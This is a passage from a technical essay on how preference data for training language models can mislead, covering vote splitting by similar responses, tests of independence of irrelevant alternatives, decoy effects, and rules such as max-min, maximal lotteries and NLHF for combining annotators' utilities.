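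In the proof, the trained policy writes only the kind of response the minority prefers, partly because the KL penalty's influence vanishes as the dataset grows. With a fixed penalty, the policy would still shift in this wrong direction, but it would not write that kind exclusively. DPO fails under the same condition.

The researchers then tried this with real text. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer just "no", while GPT-4 added background. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. On each question they told it to prefer an informative answer with probability 0.7 and a concise one with probability 0.3, and it chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, regardless of how many GPT-4 answers were on the list. They used 800 such choices to train a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and tested it on 1,000 new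 pairs.

After training on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time. After training on lists of four, with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The thought experiment predicts this result, because three GPT-4 answers sharing 70% of the choices get about 23% each, while the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%.

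The experiment used one prompt (the researchers say others gave similar results), and the simulated annotators were close to the theory's indifferent people. The lists also happened to be unbalanced enough to cause the mistake, since GPT-4 supplied 75% of the answers and its answers won 70% of the choices. If they had won 80%, the reward would have had the right sign. So the experiment shows that an ordinary reward model can make this mistake, but not how often real lists are unbalanced enough to cause it.

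### A method that fails on pairs

Inclusive learning, a method that tries to make a chatbot reflect people's varied preferences, can fail even when annotators compare only two responses. It uses the logarithm of the chatbot's probability of writing a response as the reward. If there are two kinds of response and 60% of people prefer the first, the chatbot must make each response of the first kind 1.5 times as probable as each response of the second. With ten possible responses of each kind, it writes the first kind 60% of the time, as intended. With ten of the first kind and 100 of the second, it writes the first kind only 13% of the time (15/115).

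Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are many more ways to write a thousand-word answer than a ten-word one. They prove a similar result for sequence likelihood calibration, which also compares raw probabilities. DPO avoids the problem on pairs because it measures each probability relative to the starting model's, so if the starting model already splits its probability among 100 paraphrases, the split cancels out.

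### Tests with people and with a newer model

Nobody seems to have repeated the Oppenheimer experiment with human annotators. The closest human test is an older one from robotics. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) recruited 80 people online and asked them to choose a route around an obstacle on a grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% chose the left-hand route. Other participants saw the same grid with two near-copies of the right-hand route added. A logit predicts that 23% of them would choose the left-hand route, but 41% did.

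Only 37 people saw the longer list, which is enough to reject the logit's prediction but too few to tell whether the small drop from 47.5% to 41% was real. Routes on a grid are also easy to recognise as equivalent, whereas two long paraphrases might not be.

AI judges increasingly replace annotators, so it matters whether they violate IIA too. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each label on a list. They took texts that were hard for Jev to classify and added a paraphrase of the strongest wrong label to the list. Under a logit, the right label's probability would fall from 0.66 to 0.49, but it fell only to 0.64. However, the paraphrase got about a third of the two wordings' combined probability, so Jev did not treat them as equal.

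Labels that were not paraphrases also shifted the odds between the right label and its rival, and long lists shifted them more. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label removed the dependence on the list, but the model then picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often. The labels were only a few words long, so these effects may differ in size for judges of whole responses. Still, a developer can't assume that an AI judge's choices from a list satisfy the logit just because a single model made them all.

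### Why pairs are not immune

Similar responses can't split the vote when annotators compare only two at a time, but a logit fitted to pairs still makes an assumption equivalent to IIA. For any responses A, B and C, the log-odds of choosing A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C. This fails for the three ibuprofen answers because annotators disagreed about the full page. It can also fail when all annotators rank the responses in the same order.

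Suppose half the annotators have utilities of 4, 2 and 0 for three responses, and the other half are indifferent. With λ at 1, the interested group picks the better of two neighbouring responses 88% of the time and the indifferent group 50% of the time. The average is 69%, with log-odds of 0.80. A logit that matches these rates must predict log-odds of 1.60 between the first response and the third, a win rate of 83%. But the interested group picks the first response over the third 98% of the time, so the overall win rate is 74%, with log-odds of 1.05.

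The interested group's choices between neighbouring responses are already so one-sided that doubling the difference in utility can't change them much. The same population violates IIA directly when it chooses from all three responses. The odds between the first two are 2.2 to 1 when annotators see only those two and 2.7 to 1 when they see all three, even though each annotator's choices follow a logit.

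Near-duplicates also cause problems in pairwise data. The pooled model ranks responses by Borda count, so a rival with five paraphrases counts about five times as much as a rival with one. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding a near-copy of one response can change the fitted rewards substantially. In their case study, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. The reward model scored descriptions of romance highest at first, but descriptions of art highest after the researchers added near-copies.

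*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a more extreme simulated case. With two options, the trained policy almost always chose the majority's favourite. After a third option was added to the data, it almost always chose the other of the original two. The paper's alternative, the maximal lottery, picks a response, or a random mixture of responses, that no other beats by majority. It chose the same option with and without the third.

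### What each remedy repairs

The simplest remedy is to remove near-duplicates before anyone sees the list. This would fix the problem in the thought experiment, but two answers can split a vote without sharing many words. The three GPT-4 answers about Oppenheimer competed because they were all informative, and a filter for copied text might keep all of them. A filter could also treat two ibuprofen answers as duplicates when they differ only in the dosage, even though one of them may be dangerous.

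Procaccia and colleagues keep the duplicates but give them less weight. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. The fit weights each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights, so a response and its near-copy roughly share the weight that one alone would have had. In the Paris study, the average rewards for the three topics were about the same with and without the copies when this method was used. The method depends on the chosen measure of distance, and the researchers make no claim about how common near-copies are in real datasets.

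Bobu and colleagues apply a similar idea to choices from a list. They divide each option's weight in the logit by its total similarity to everything on the list:

P(i) ∝ exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ s(i, j)

Here s(i, j) is 1 for identical options and near 0 for unrelated ones. Three copies of a route then count as one route.

#### Nested logit

Economists' traditional answer to the red bus is the nested logit. The analyst puts similar options into groups, called nests, and lets options in the same nest share part of their random utility. With λ at 1, the probability of option i in nest B is

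P(i) = P(B) · exp(Vᵢ/ρ) / exp(I_B)

P(B) = exp(ρ·I_B) / Σ_C exp(ρ·I_C)

I_B = ln Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ/ρ), summing over the options in B

ρ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the model is an ordinary logit. As ρ approaches 0, equally good options in a nest become perfect substitutes and count as one. I_B is a logsum, and in an ordinary logit each duplicate option increases it, so adding a second colour of bus wrongly counts as making commuters better off.

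If a car and two colours of bus have equal utility, the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^ρ). The share is 33% when ρ is 1, 41% when ρ is 0.5, and close to 50% when ρ is near 0. In the route experiment, the fitted ρ is about 0.24.

For text, the developer would have to define nests by a rule that works for every prompt, such as grouping answers that give the same advice or using a clustering algorithm to group similar ones. But responses resemble one another in several ways at once, so a short answer with a warning belongs with both the short answers and the cautious ones. Versions of the model with overlapping nests allow for this but have more parameters to estimate. IIA also still holds within each nest.

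The lists also have to vary. In the thought experiment, a ρ near 0 with a preference for the majority's kind produces exactly the same shares as a ρ of 1 with a preference for the minority's kind. Lists with different numbers of similar responses would distinguish these two cases.

A nested logit also predicts that annotators will choose more consistently between similar responses, which share a nest, than between dissimilar ones with the same difference in utility. The choice probability is the usual σ(V₁ − V₂) for two responses from different nests, but σ((V₁ − V₂)/ρ) for two from the same nest. This seems plausible, since it is easier to pick the better of two versions of an answer than to compare an explanation with a poem. A developer could build this into a pairwise reward model by letting λ depend on how similar the responses are.

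#### Mixed logit

Mixed logit addresses the cause of the problem when that cause is differences in taste, provided that tastes vary over a feature that separates the two kinds of response. But each person in the model still follows a logit, so duplicates gain share within each person's choices. If dog lovers and cat lovers each prefer their own animal by 3 units, adding "feline" reduces the share of "dog" from 50% to 47%. If the preference is only 1 unit, the share falls to 37%, not much better than the ordinary logit's 33%. Adding a random term shared by "cat" and "feline", as a nested logit does, would fix this.

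#### Breaking lists into pairs

Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice from a list into several pairwise choices, which they say could be more robust. Whether it helps depends on what the annotator did. If the annotator only picked a favourite, the usual conversion records that the favourite beat every other response on the list. In the thought experiment, annotators pick a given majority response in 30% of lists, so it beats the minority response there, and they pick the minority response in 40%. In the remaining 30%, they pick the other majority response, and the conversion records nothing about the first two. The log-odds are therefore ln(4/3) in favour of the minority response, as before.

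If annotators rank the whole list, everyone in the majority places both of its responses above the minority's, so each wins 60% of its pairs against the minority's response. For each method, the table shows the fitted reward of the minority's response minus that of the majority's in this example, so a positive number means the method orders them wrongly.

| Data and method | Difference in reward |
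|---|---|
| Direct comparison of one response of each kind | −0.41 |
| Favourite of three, logit | +0.29 |
| Favourite of three, converted to pairs | +0.29 |
| Full ranking, converted to pairs | −0.41 |
| Full ranking, Plackett-Luce | −0.69 |
| Favourite of three, nested logit with ρ near 0 | −0.41 |
| Favourite of three, similarity-weighted logit | −0.41 |

Plackett-Luce gets the order right but exaggerates the difference, because it also assumes IIA at each stage of the ranking. Datasets such as Community Alignment, in which annotators pick one of four responses, can suffer from vote splitting however developers convert the choices. Meta deliberately made the four responses different, which should reduce the problem.

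### Testing for IIA

*Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (Hausman and McFadden, 1984) proposed the best-known test of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If IIA holds, an analyst can ignore some of the options and still estimate the same taste weights.

1. Fit a logit to all the choices. Call the estimates b and their covariance matrix C.
2. Delete one or more options, along with every choice of a deleted option.
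3. Refit the logit to what remains, which gives estimates b₀ and covariance matrix C₀.
4. Calculate H = (b₀ − b)ᵀ(C₀ − C)⁻¹(b₀ − b).

If IIA is true and the sample is large, H follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each weight compared. A large value means the estimates moved more than sampling error can explain. An alternative is to fit a nested logit and test whether ρ equals 1.

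The test has a poor record. H is sometimes negative, which a chi-squared variable can't be. Vijverberg (2011), in *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test*, attributes the negative values to an improper variance matrix and warns that this matrix can make the result invalid even when H is positive. With the correct matrix, the statistic behaves roughly as it should in small samples. Tests that delete options have also performed very badly in small-sample simulations, both at accepting a true logit model and at rejecting a false one. Statistical Horizons, a statistics training company, says that the result of any IIA test depends critically on how the analyst parameterises the model.

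Deleting one of the two majority responses in the thought experiment leaves choices that divide 0.3 to 0.4, so the estimated difference is still ln(4/3). H is zero, although the data violate IIA about as severely as possible. The test removes an option from the data after people have chosen, so it can't show that those who picked the deleted response would have switched to its twin. The lists of four answers about Oppenheimer would pass the test for the same reason.

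Developers can run a better test because, unlike most transport planners, they control which options people see. They can randomly assign some annotators to choose between two responses and others to choose among the same two plus a paraphrase of one, shuffling the order. If the paraphrase and its original split the original's choices evenly, as in the red bus example, the odds between the first two responses will change by a factor of 2, or 0.69 in log-odds. With 200 choices in each condition, the standard error of that change is about 0.22. The choices can come from many prompts, so annotators don't have to judge the same one repeatedly.

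### When the list changes the person

The same experiment can reveal the attraction effect, which differences in taste can't explain. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that adding an inferior option can make a similar, better one more popular. *Instructed to Bias* (2023), which applies their design to language models, describes the set-up. Some people choose between two options, each better in one respect. Others also see a decoy, a third option that is worse than the first in every respect but not worse than the second in every respect. The attraction effect is a rise in the first option's share when the decoy is added. A list of ibuprofen answers could easily contain a decoy, such as a second full-page answer that is clumsier and omits a warning.

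Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect in 1989. People become more likely to choose an option when a new one makes it the middle of the range. For example, annotators choosing between a three-paragraph answer and a shorter one might pick the three-paragraph answer more often if a full-page answer is added.

No random utility model can produce the attraction effect if the distribution of tastes stays fixed. Let A be the competitor, B the option that resembles the decoy, and C the decoy. To choose B from all three, a person must prefer it to both A and C. Everyone who does so would also have chosen B over A alone. Therefore

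P(B from A, B and C) = P(U_B > U_A and U_B > U_C) ≤ P(U_B > U_A) = P(B from A and B)

Adding a new option can lower B's share of choices but can't raise it. Economists call this property regularity, and it holds for every logit, mixed logit and nested logit in this section, however many groups or features the model has. If a response's share rises when the list gets longer, a developer therefore can't fix the model by adding more types of annotator.

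A compromise effect is sometimes compatible with fixed tastes, because the middle option can gain on one rival without increasing its own share. But this requires the new option to draw more heavily from the far end of the range than from the middle. Most people who switch to a full-page answer presumably liked the three-paragraph answer better than the one-line answer, so differences in taste would usually lower the three-paragraph answer's odds against the one-line answer.

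The inequality also assumes that annotators learn nothing from the list. An annotator who reads about blood thinners in a third response may judge the first two differently. That change would come from new knowledge and might improve their judgement, but a fixed random utility model can't represent it either.

### Whether context effects occur with text

The attraction effect may depend on describing options with numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 38 studies. They found the effect in four of the five cases in which numbers alone described the options, in two of the five that added a picture or verbal description, and in none of the remaining 27, in which people could taste, see or otherwise judge at least one quality without a number. In one study, a decoy raised the share of people choosing a risky gamble from 21% to 37% when the odds appeared as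 percentages, but only from 34% to 35% when a shaded wheel showed the same odds.

Decoys sometimes made people less likely to choose the option they were meant to favor. When the researchers added diluted grape Kool-Aid to a choice between normal grape and cherry, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%, although this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, found a reliable attraction effect in only 11 of 91 attempts.

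Frederick and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with short descriptions of restaurants and about twice as many people, and found no attraction effect. In another replication, the effect appeared when people saw quality ratings with verbal descriptions and disappeared when they saw only the descriptions. This is the best reason to expect little attraction effect among chatbot responses, which rarely come with ratings.

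Research on search engines gives some evidence on the other side. In *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) analysed records of 2,685 queries from three user studies. People were more likely to click on a document, and rated it more useful, when a similar but less relevant one (a decoy) appeared nearby. People who knew little about the topic gave documents with decoys especially high ratings. But the researchers did not assign decoys at random, so documents with decoys may have differed in other ways. People can also click on more than one result, so a rise in clicks doesn't violate regularity.

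In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) studied a task closer to annotation, in which paid workers judged how relevant documents were. According to Chen and colleagues, workers rated an irrelevant document as more relevant when they saw it beside a clearly worse one. These were also ratings, and the worse document may have shifted them by changing how workers used the scale. Such effects would be unsurprising if, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, annotators often construct preferences on the spot from contextual cues.

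The results for AI judges conflict. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both showed the attraction effect when choosing between job candidates, and GPT-4 also showed a strong compromise effect. The candidates were described by short lists of qualifications, much as marketing studies describe products by numbers. Rajput and colleagues found the opposite of attraction in Jev, where a label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer.

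A reward model could take the whole list as input, so that a response's score depends on its rivals. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019) develops such models for choices in general. These might predict annotators' choices better, but a chatbot's user usually sees only one response, and it isn't clear which list a developer should use to score it. A less ambitious approach is to show each response with varied, randomly chosen sets of rivals, which prevents a single decoy from determining the response's reward.

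## Combining people's utilities into one objective

A developer who knows what annotators want still has to decide what the model should do when they want different things. Transport planners face a similar decision when they weigh the benefits of a new railway line against its cost, because some travellers gain more than others and some gain nothing. Economists developed a method for this that adds up the value of the options open to each person.

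### The value of a menu

Suppose a person chooses from a menu of options with modelled utilities V₁ to V_J, and λ is 1. The person gets the utility of the best option, so the menu is worth the expected maximum. The maximum is below t only if every option's utility is below t. For independent Gumbel terms, this has probability

Πⱼ exp(−exp(−(t − Vⱼ))) = exp(−exp(−(t − S))), where S = ln Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

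This is the Gumbel distribution again, shifted by the logsum S. Its mean is S plus 0.577, the mean of a single ε. The 0.577 is the same for every menu, so it cancels when menus are compared.

With two options whose utilities are 1 and 0, the logsum is ln(e + 1), or 1.31. This is more than the better option's modelled utility, because the person sometimes has an unmodelled reason to prefer the other one. Since ln Pⱼ equals Vⱼ − S, the logsum has two parts:

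S = Σⱼ PⱼVⱼ − Σⱼ Pⱼ ln Pⱼ

The expected modelled utility of the chosen option is 0.73. The remaining 0.58 is the entropy of the choice, which represents the benefit of choosing for reasons the analyst can't see.

That benefit is real only if the person has real reasons for sometimes choosing the option that looks worse. *The logsum as an evaluation measure* (de Jong, Daly and colleagues, 2005) points out that utility can look random because the analyst can't measure it perfectly or because people make mistakes. If the person picks the worse option only by mistake, the menu is worth 0.73, and the person would be better off receiving the better option without a choice. Apparent randomness in annotators' choices could likewise come from unmeasured reasons or from mistakes.

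Duplicate options inflate the logsum, as in the example with two colours of bus. Adding an exact copy of the better option raises it from 1.31 to 1.86, although nobody is better off.

### Converting utility to money

Planners convert a change in the logsum to money by dividing it by c, the marginal utility of income, which is the utility of one more dollar. If the fare enters the model as a simple weighted term, c is the fare's weight with the sign reversed. The benefit of a project to one person is then

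(1/c) · (logsum after − logsum before)

For example, a traveller might have the earlier weights of −0.04 per minute and −0.20 per dollar, and utilities of 1 for the train and 0 for the car. A project that makes the train ten minutes faster raises the train's utility to 1.4 and the logsum from 1.31 to 1.62, a gain worth $1.54 per trip. Ten minutes are worth $2 to someone who would have taken the train anyway and less to someone who switches from the car.

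Most planners use a simpler approximation, the rule of a half, which multiplies the saving by the average of the old and new numbers of trips. The train's share rises from 73% to 80%, so the rule gives $1.53. The rule becomes less accurate for large changes because it treats the demand curve as a straight line.

Economists usually credit Williams (1977) with introducing the logsum as a measure of benefit, though de Jong and colleagues trace its use in evaluation back to 1969. Small and Rosen connected such measures to standard welfare economics in 1981. De Jong and colleagues found that planners still rarely used logsums to assess projects, and the rule of a half was still standard in Britain twenty years after that finding. *Welfare Appraisal under Land Use Change* (Nellthorp, Batley and colleagues, 2025), a report to the UK Department for Transport, proposes extending the rule because it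 omits changes in what people can do at their destinations.

The conversion assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person before and after the project. This is reasonable when the gain is small relative to income, as with a faster train. It is doubtful for a road charge that takes a large share of a poor commuter's budget, and the correct formula is then much more complicated. The calculation also assumes that the project leaves the random part of utility unchanged.

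### The same formula in KL-penalised training

The logsum also appears in the objective that developers use to train a policy. For each prompt, the highest value any policy can reach is the constant from the objective's exact solution, κ ln Z(x), which equals

κ ln(average over y from π_ref of exp(r(x, y)/κ))

This is a logsum with 1/κ in place of λ and each response weighted by its probability under the starting model. As κ grows, the value approaches the starting model's average reward, and as κ shrinks, it approaches the highest reward available.

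Suppose κ is 1 and the starting model writes two responses equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0. The best policy writes the better response 73% of the time, the same rate at which the person in the first example chose the better option. The objective's value is 0.62, which is an average reward of 0.73 minus a penalty of 0.11. The ordinary logsum is 1.31, which is larger by ln 2 because it sums the exponentiated rewards instead of averaging them. Because the objective uses an average, adding copies of a response doesn't change its value, provided that the starting model splits the response's probability among the copies.

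The parallel fails because the policy chooses the response for the reader. A traveller sees every option and takes the one that suits them that morning, whereas a policy samples a response without access to the reader's ε, and the reader usually gets only that response. Variety in the policy's responses therefore doesn't give a single reader the benefit that entropy represents when people choose for themselves.

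### One response, a personal response or several drafts

This matters, for example, when one of two equally large groups has utilities of 2 and 0 for two responses and the other has 0 and 2.

| Calculation | Value per person |
|---|---|
| Everyone receives the same response | 1 |
| Logsum of the averaged utilities | 1.69 |
| Each group receives its preferred response | 2 |
| Everyone chooses freely between the two | 2.13 |

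The figure of 1.69 applies to no actual person, since averaging the utilities first creates an imaginary person who is indifferent between the responses and benefits from having a choice only because of ε. A developer who used this figure would overstate the value of a shared response and understate the value of giving people a choice.

Most of the gain from free choice comes from matching responses to groups, which personalisation can also do if the user's group can be identified. The earlier example of an annotator with four recorded choices suggests an accuracy of 84%, at which personalised responses are worth 1.68. Showing both drafts is then better unless reading the extra one reduces utility by more than 0.45. If ε consists entirely of mistakes, free choice is worth only 1.76, so accurate personalisation is better and the case for showing both drafts is weaker.

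The drafts also have to be of different kinds. A policy that writes both kinds of response equally often will produce two of the same kind half the time. If drafts of the same kind are identical, this reduces the value of two independent drafts to 1.56. A heavily optimised policy may write only one kind. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that learn several reward models and use them to produce a deliberately varied set of responses. This seems well suited to requests for a poem or a difficult email, where people can quickly tell which draft they like.

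Neither approach suits every prompt. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, and Shirali and colleagues think a single policy may be better where truth or safety matters more than individual taste. The ibuprofen answer can vary in length between users, but it should always state the same maximum dose.

### The case for average utility

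When everyone must get the same policy, the developer needs a rule for trading one person's utility against another's. The best-known argument for averaging utilities is John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If each person's preferences over lotteries follow expected utility theory, society's do too, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem applies naturally to language models, because a policy is a lottery over responses.

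It doesn't say what the weights should be, and its treatment of lotteries is open to challenge. In the two-group example, average utility is 1 whether the policy always writes the first response or tosses a coin between them. Many people would think the coin fairer, because it gives both groups a chance. Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967.

Shirali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the limits of the data. They consider rules that combine different user types' utilities for a response into one score. They prove, under mild conditions, that if a rule ranks responses the same way under every set of utilities consistent with the comparisons, it must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. Weighting each person equally then gives average utility.

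Comparisons don't determine the constant added to each type's utilities. Suppose type A's utilities for two responses are 4 and 2, and type B's are 1 and 1.5. Adding 10 to both of one type's utilities can change which response a rule for combining them selects.

| Rule | Original utilities | 10 added for type A | 10 added for type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Response 1 | Response 1 | Response 1 |
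| Highest minimum | Response 2 | Response 2 | Response 1 |
| Highest product | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 1 |

The theorem covers only rules that score a response from that response's utilities alone. A developer could instead measure each type's gain over the starting model's average response. The unknown constant then cancels, so the smallest gain and the product of gains are well defined. However, this makes the starting model the standard of fairness. If it already serves type A well, type A has little left to gain, and a rule that maximises the smallest gain will favour type A further.

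The ranking of policies by average utility also depends on the unit chosen for each type's utility. Ranking them by the product of the types' gains avoids this problem, because doubling one type's gains doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. However, the product ranking makes sense only for policies that leave every type better off.

### Helping the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF*, the latent class method described earlier, maximises the utility of the worst-off group. In the example with three groups of readers and three lengths of summary, the max-min policy always writes medium-length summaries, which gives every group a utility of 1. Always writing short summaries, or always writing long ones, would raise the average to 1.33 but leave two groups with nothing. Someone who objects to leaving any group with nothing could reasonably accept the lower average.

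Max-min doesn't necessarily favour people with a lot at stake. In the earlier population, 70% prefer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer B by 5. If each person's less preferred response has a utility of 0, the max-min policy writes A five times in six, so that both groups expect 0.83. The minority gains so much from each B that it needs few of them to match the majority's expected utility. Maximising average utility would instead mean always writing B, which gives an average of 1.5.

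The rule also ignores the size of groups, so a group with 1% of users counts as much as one with half. Splitting the population into smaller groups can change the policy. A small group's estimated reward is also likely to be noisy, so the group that appears worst off may be the one with the largest estimation error. Halpern and colleagues add that egalitarian objectives such as this need more than one comparison per annotator. Even with more comparisons, the developer must choose a zero point and a unit for each group's utility.

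### Voting rules

Voting rules avoid comparing people's utilities by using only how often people prefer one response to another. A pooled reward model already ranks responses by one such rule, the Borda count. Another rule, the maximal lottery, chooses the mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. Its result doesn't depend on how often each response appears in the data. If majorities of equal size prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it gives each response a probability of one third. If one response beats all the others, the rule always selects it.

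Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a policy towards this target. Two copies of the policy play a game in which each writes a response and the one people would prefer wins. At equilibrium, neither copy can improve its chances by changing its responses. Developers can add a KL penalty for both players, as in ordinary training. NLHF needs a model that predicts pairwise preferences, but that model doesn't have to give each response a single score, so it can represent cyclic preferences.

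The maximal lottery has the usual drawback of methods that ignore utilities. In the 70–30 population, it always selects A because A wins 51% of comparisons. According to Halpern and colleagues, exact duplicates of a response don't affect how the lottery treats the other responses, but near-duplicates can, however close they are.

A voting rule may also lose its guarantees when a developer builds it into a reward model. Halpern and colleagues credit Ge and co-authors (2024) with the proof that a reward model that is a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference. The proof covers a broad class of convex losses, including the logistic loss, so switching to another loss in that class does not solve the problem. A developer could instead constrain the reward to respect every unanimous preference. If each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of the same features, some reward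 always satisfies this constraint, because any single annotator's weights do.

### How much average utility the rules can lose

The cost of relying on comparisons can be measured by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method could lose half the achievable utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for populations in which everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and everyone chooses by a logit with the same λ. Their main result is that with unlimited data but only one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

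D = (λ/2) · (1 + exp(−λ))/(1 − exp(−λ))

when there are many possible responses. NLHF achieves this bound exactly.

The proof that no method can do better uses a population whose comparisons don't show which response has the highest average utility. Let λ be 4.6, so that a person choosing between two responses whose utilities differ by 1 picks the higher-utility one 99% of the time. Suppose 1% of people value one special response at 1 and the rest at 0, while the other 99% value the special response at 0 and each of the rest at about 0.0043. Across the population, each response in any pair is then chosen half the time. The special response has 2.34 times the average utility of any other, but no method can identify it from these comparisons alone.

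The proof for NLHF depends on how much the logistic function bends. Let L be its slope at zero, which is 1/4, and let ℓ be its average slope between 0 and λ, which is (σ(λ) − 1/2)/λ. For any two policies, one can show that

win rate of the first − 1/2 ≤ λ(L · its average utility − ℓ · the other's average utility)

The NLHF policy wins at least half its comparisons against any policy allowed by the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility. The right-hand side therefore can't be negative when the NLHF policy is the first policy and the best policy is the second. So the best policy's average utility is at most D = L/ℓ times that of the NLHF policy.

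Standard RLHF has weaker guarantees. Without a KL limit, it selects the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most D². The table shows how the bounds grow with λ.

| λ | Choice of the better response when utilities differ by 1 | NLHF's distortion | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

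The guarantees get worse as people choose more consistently, because when people nearly always pick the response they prefer, their choices show almost nothing about how much they prefer it. Losses can be large even in ordinary examples such as the 70–30 population. Rescaled so that the largest utility is 1, this population has a λ of 5 and a guarantee of 2.53. NLHF selects A, and the actual ratio is 2.14.

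With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with λ. In the paper's example, most comparisons involve a popular response that the starting model almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the two responses the policy can realistically choose between, and ranks these two in the wrong order. If the responses in each compared pair aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis, while NLHF's guarantee stays at D in all these cases.

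These are worst-case results, and they don't show that NLHF does better on ordinary data. The obvious precaution is to have annotators compare responses drawn from the starting model, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case. They also assume that people's utilities are comparable and on the same 0-to-1 scale. With more than one comparison per person, a suitable method could avoid the lower bound by using the links between a person's choices to find the special response.

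### A guarantee for each group

A policy with a good guarantee for the whole population may still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend NLHF to users whose group memberships the system knows. Their method learns a policy for each group and gives each user a mixture of the policies for their groups. With enough data, it achieves distortion D within every group at once, even when groups overlap. A group whose members share a favourite response can do nearly as well as possible. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

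The researchers tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and measured how each policy did on ratings held out from training. The six overlapping groups included one containing everyone and others defined by age, expertise and gender. Each policy's score is its distortion in the group where it did worst.

| Policy | Coffee ratings by people | Ratings of six answers by a language model |
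|---|---|---|
| NLHF for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Untrained policy, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, the worst-off group did better under the untrained policy than under NLHF. Training on everyone's comparisons raised average utility but made several groups worse off. The groupwise method avoided this, though it did only slightly better than choosing coffees at random. The researchers picked the coffee groups by judgement after looking at some of the data, so the gain might be smaller with groups chosen in advance. In the second test, a language model played different personas and rated answers to "Why is the sky blue?" Random choice did badly there, partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

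### Whether money makes utilities comparable

Average utility, max-min and distortion all require a common unit of utility across people. Choices alone don't provide one, because strong preferences and low noise can produce the same choices. Halpern and colleagues mention that response times might help, since people may decide faster when their preference is strong. But some people decide faster about everything, so response times aren't directly comparable across people either.

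Transport planners add up people's gains in money, which tends to favour projects in rich areas. Suppose a faster train saves two travellers ten minutes each, and this is a gain of 0.4 on the fitted utility scale for both. If a dollar is worth 0.10 on that scale to the richer traveller and 0.40 to the poorer one, their gains are worth $4 and $1. A planner who adds up dollars therefore counts the richer traveller's ten minutes four times as heavily.

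Economists have traditionally argued that if the total gain is positive, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Critics answer that the winners rarely compensate them. A planner can instead give more weight to poorer people's dollars, but choosing those weights requires judging how much a dollar matters to people with different incomes, which is the comparison between people that measuring gains in money seemed to avoid. Using one value of travel time for everyone is simpler, but it ignores differences in how much people would pay to save time.

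Measuring benefits in money therefore lets planners add them up consistently, but it doesn't show that the result is fair. Nellthorp and colleagues note that analysts can split their logsum formula by income group to show who gains. Developers could similarly report how each candidate policy changes each group's estimated utility, which doesn't require agreeing on a common unit. If one policy is better for every group, the choice of unit doesn't matter. Otherwise, the report at least shows which groups the decision favours.

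### Weighting the annotators

A planner sums utilities over a sample of travellers, weighting each traveller by the number of people they represent. Pooled reward models usually weight every comparison equally, so an annotator who makes 500 comparisons counts ten times as much as one who makes 50. Dividing each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its annotator made would give every annotator equal weight.

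If the annotators differ from the people the model will serve, weighting annotators equally can misrepresent users' preferences. Suppose 80% of annotators but only half of users are under 35. Younger people prefer A by 1 unit and older people prefer B by 2. The annotators' average favours A by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, while the users' average favours B by 0.5. The standard correction divides each group's share of users by its share of annotators, so younger annotators get a weight of 0.625 and older ones 2.5. This reduces precision, so 400 annotators weighted this way provide about as much information as 256 with equal weights.

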